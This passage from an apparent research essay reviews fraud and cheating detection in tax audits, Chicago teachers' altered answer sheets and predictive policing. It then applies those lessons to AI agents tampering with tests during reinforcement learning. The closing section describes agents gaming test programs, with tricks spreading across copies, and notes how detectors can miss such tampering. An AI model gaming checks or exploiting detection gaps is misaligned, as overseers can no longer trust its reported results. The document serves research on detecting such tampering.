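The model underestimated the miss rate even when its assumptions about detection held, and did worse when they did not. Its 80% intervals should have contained the true miss rate in about 80 of 100 data sets, but did so in 47 when the frauds were hidden at random and in only 2 when the less suspicious frauds were hidden more often. The main benefit of allowing for missed fraud was more realistic probabilities. It barely changed the model's ranking of firms, as one would expect with a single miss rate.

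On the real data, the model estimated a miss rate of 14%, with a 90% interval of 3% to 28%, and about five hidden frauds. The simulations suggest these estimates could easily be too low. The estimates also apply only to firms the authority had already singled out, so they do not conflict with the much lower detection rate for US companies.

To check the ranking, the researchers hid the label of one confirmed violator at a time and refitted the model, which on average ranked the hidden violator above 97% of the unlabeled firms. This shows that the model can find frauds like those inspectors have already found. Reinspection provides more independent evidence. Of the six unlabeled firms with the highest estimated risk, the tax authority had already reinspected two for its own reasons, and both had broken the rules. It then selected the other four for inspection. The two confirmations are encouraging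 but are weak evidence about the miss rate, especially since the authority may have reinspected those firms because they looked suspicious.

The model's choice of evidence may be its most useful idea for other fields. A firm controls the figures it reports, but has much less control over whom it trades with or what those firms report. The model therefore used three networks of relationships between firms as well as the firms' own data. Two of the six high-risk firms were rated high-risk because of the networks, although their own data pointed away from fraud. In the simulation where less suspicious frauds were hidden more often, a model without the network ranked hidden frauds only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.72 with the network.

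### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and school administrators who had raised their pupils' scores by cheating. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes. They did not have the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures.

Their first clue was a large rise in scores that did not last. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them, but a score raised by cheating usually falls back the next year. The researchers ranked each class's gain against those of other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, then added the square of one year's rank to the square of 1 minus the next year's rank. A class that ranked at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next would score 1.8, while a class that ranked at 0.5 both years would score 0.5.

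The second clue was suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same correct answers to several consecutive questions for many pupils, so the researchers measured how unlikely the most unusual block of identical answers was, given the pupils' past scores and backgrounds. They also measured how similar the answers were overall, and checked whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions and whether pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

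A class can have odd answers or volatile scores by chance, so neither clue proves cheating. Across most classes the two clues were only weakly related, but among those with the most suspicious answers, the share with extreme score changes rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt assumed that the weak relationship would have held for these classes too if nobody had cheated, and attributed the excess to cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that cheating affected between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes a year.

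They then altered real answers to see how much cheating the method would miss. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it flagged the class only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases, and only 34% if the altered questions were scattered. When they simulated similar gains from good teaching, it falsely flagged only 2% of classes. The estimate of around 5% is therefore probably too low, and it excludes other kinds of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

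### Retests under supervision

The school system then gave the researchers an unusual chance to check their method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested 117 classes a few weeks after the spring 2002 test, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets. The researchers suspected 76 of them of cheating. The other 41 classes served as comparisons, and some had made large gains without suspicious answers. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

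| Type of class | Reading gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison classes kept nearly all their gains on the retest, so the large falls in the other classes are strong evidence of cheating. Pupils may try less hard on a retest that does not count, but this would have lowered scores in the comparison classes too. The school system began investigating 29 classes.

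The retests give much weaker evidence about cheating that the method missed. The random group had only 24 classes, so at a cheating rate of 5% it would have included about one class with cheating. Another four classes were retested because of anonymous tips and would not otherwise have been suspicious enough to include. Their reading scores fell by 6.8 points on average, which suggests that the method had overlooked some cheating, though four classes are too few to estimate how much.

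Jacob and Levitt also used the retests to improve their method. They had originally given all four measures of suspicious answers equal weight, but one of them, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, best predicted the falls in scores. They caution that extreme cases were heavily overrepresented among the retested classes, so the new weights might not suit ordinary ones. A company that trained a judge mainly on audits of its most suspicious records would face the same problem.

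### Police records with no independent check

Police data can be misleading because officers falsified it or because it accurately records unlawful police work. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) call both "dirty data" in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. A department falsifies its records if it reclassifies serious crimes as minor ones to improve its statistics. If officers stop people illegally in one neighbourhood, each record of a stop may be accurate, but together the records distort the picture of where crime happens.

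The researchers examined 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing systems while under official investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal policing. These systems predict where crimes will happen or who is likely to be involved in them. Official investigations and court proceedings provided independent evidence of the misconduct. The researchers compared the dates of the misconduct with those of the predictive systems and looked for evidence that the systems had used data from the period of misconduct.

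"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" examined whether police data affected by misconduct had been used in predictive policing, and the strength of its evidence varied by place. In Chicago, it found that such data had gone directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, it found extensive evidence of misconduct and an extremely high risk that the data had been or could be used. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the misconduct was well documented, but too little information about the predictive systems was public for a proper assessment.

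The study shows that developers can build a system on records from a period of known misconduct, and that outsiders may be unable to find out whether they did. It does not measure how many records were false or how much they changed the predictions. That would require comparing a system's predictions with and without the affected data, ideally against a measure of crime that does not depend on police activity, such as a survey of victims.

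This kind of system can also influence its own future data. If it sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. A judge that selects which agent attempts become training examples could similarly reinforce its own mistakes, unless someone checks a sample of the attempts it rejects.

### What carries over to AI agents

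These cases most closely resemble agents' records in that the people who assigned the labels had limited time and noticed some kinds of cheating more easily than others. The incentives are similar too. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils met national reading norms, and later stopped promoting pupils who failed the test. Jacob and Levitt estimated that in classes one standard deviation below average, these policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from a base of 1.1%. Stronger classes, which had less to gain, showed no significant change.

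People who cheat usually know that they are cheating and try to hide it, but agents often don't, as the comments in HACKTRACE showed. Tampering by agents could therefore be easier to find than accounting fraud, at least until training penalises the visible signs.

Agents can also change their behavior much faster than people can. A Chicago teacher had one chance a year to cheat on the test and might never learn which patterns had aroused suspicion, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning can make thousands of attempts and learn from each result. A detection rate estimated from several years of company accounts may stay roughly right for the next year, but an estimate for an agent could be out of date after one more round of training.

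Cheating by different companies or teachers is also more varied than tampering by copies of one agent. Most of the Chicago cases looked like the work of individual teachers, though some schools showed signs of organised cheating. Copies of an agent behave alike, so a trick that works can spread through a large part of the records at once, as it did in Countdown-Code. This uniformity could also help investigators, because understanding one case may lead them to thousands of others.

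The biggest advantage of agents' records is that developers can often measure the result again. A finished program stays the same, so a developer can run new hidden tests on it months later. Pupils, by contrast, forget things or try less hard on a second test, and a company's past finances are hard to reconstruct. Logs kept outside the agent's control could serve the same purpose as trading partners' records in the Greek study. Checking results is harder for tasks whose effects lie outside the computer, such as persuading a customer or arranging a delivery.

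Developers may also find natural experiments of their own. Suppose a company discovers a flaw in one of its test programs and carefully rechecks every success that program recorded. It could compare the rate of tampering it finds with the rate found in similar tasks under other test programs, much as Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies. This comparison assumes that tampering was equally common in both groups, but agents may have tampered more often where the flaw made it easy. Rechecking a random sample of tasks would avoid this problem.
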